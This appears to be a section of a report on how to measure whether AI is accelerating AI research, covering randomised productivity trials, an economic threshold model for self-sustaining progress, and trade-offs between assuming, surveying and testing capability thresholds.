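Randomised trials are a better way to find out what effect AI had. Researchers decide at random when developers may use AI, then compare how quickly they work with and without it. In 2025 METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI lowered their productivity. The result provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But METR's experience with such trials left it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, which helps explain why it distrusts surveys.

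A trial would not need to be very large to detect a doubling of individual speed. Suppose task times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. Each group would then need about 15.7 / (ln f)² tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change by a factor of f. That is about 33 tasks per group to detect a doubling, but about 800 to detect a 15 per cent gain from one model to the next. Researchers could therefore run a useful trial of everyday tasks fairly quickly. But a doubling of individual speed would not establish that the pace of AI progress had doubled, and a trial of whole research projects would take far longer.

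### An economic estimate

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or computing power. In their model, it would if

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and put the third quantity at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

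Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how large the gain has been. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI gave no speed-up then and a fourfold speed-up by 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported, the speed-up grew by an average factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they expect the gain in research as a whole to be smaller than the gain in people's own tasks. An average gain of 15 per cent per point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold.

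But the average can hide a recent change. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as fast after the first ten points and four times as fast after all 16. Each of the last six points would then have raised their speed by about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

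The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below their 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the return is lower and the threshold higher. So the calculation can't reliably show whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

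It also doesn't answer Anthropic's question directly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate mathematical model, implies that improvements can start to compound before anybody sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast without compounding. A company's pace could therefore double because of heavy spending, or seem normal even though a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

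### Assuming, judging and measuring

When models reach the top of the tests, an assessor can assume that they have the ability being tested. This is sensible if the safeguard takes little work, as the sabotage reports did. It would be much harder to justify if passing the threshold meant that a company had to stop training new models. And if a company treats every new model as past the threshold, that assumption won't help it notice when one actually is.

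Asking employees for their judgement is quicker than building a new test and can cover things that short tasks miss. Employees who have used a model for weeks know whether it loses track of a project or misunderstands what colleagues want. METR suggests improving their answers by asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and allowing exact percentages. A company could also ask for predictions it can check later, such as whether a model will finish a particular project without help by a given date. It would then learn whose judgement to trust, but it would still need outsiders to check conclusions that affect its own plans.

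Better tests would be more convincing, but they take a lot of work to make. To measure a time horizon of 270 hours directly, METR would need tasks of about that length. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take 16,200 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Several people could share the work, but new models might still pass the tests soon after METR finished them.

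Companies' own records may be a cheaper source of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR has recommended that Anthropic report some of the same figures. An auditor could check the spending figures against a company's accounts, but could not check an employee's impression of a model that way. These figures would narrow the range of plausible answers, though they would still require judgement.

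In the November 2026 statement that Zinner quotes, Anthropic declared its threshold met based on an expectation that outsiders can't verify, rather than a demonstrated doubling. But waiting for that demonstration would have been less cautious if improvements can compound before the acceleration becomes visible.
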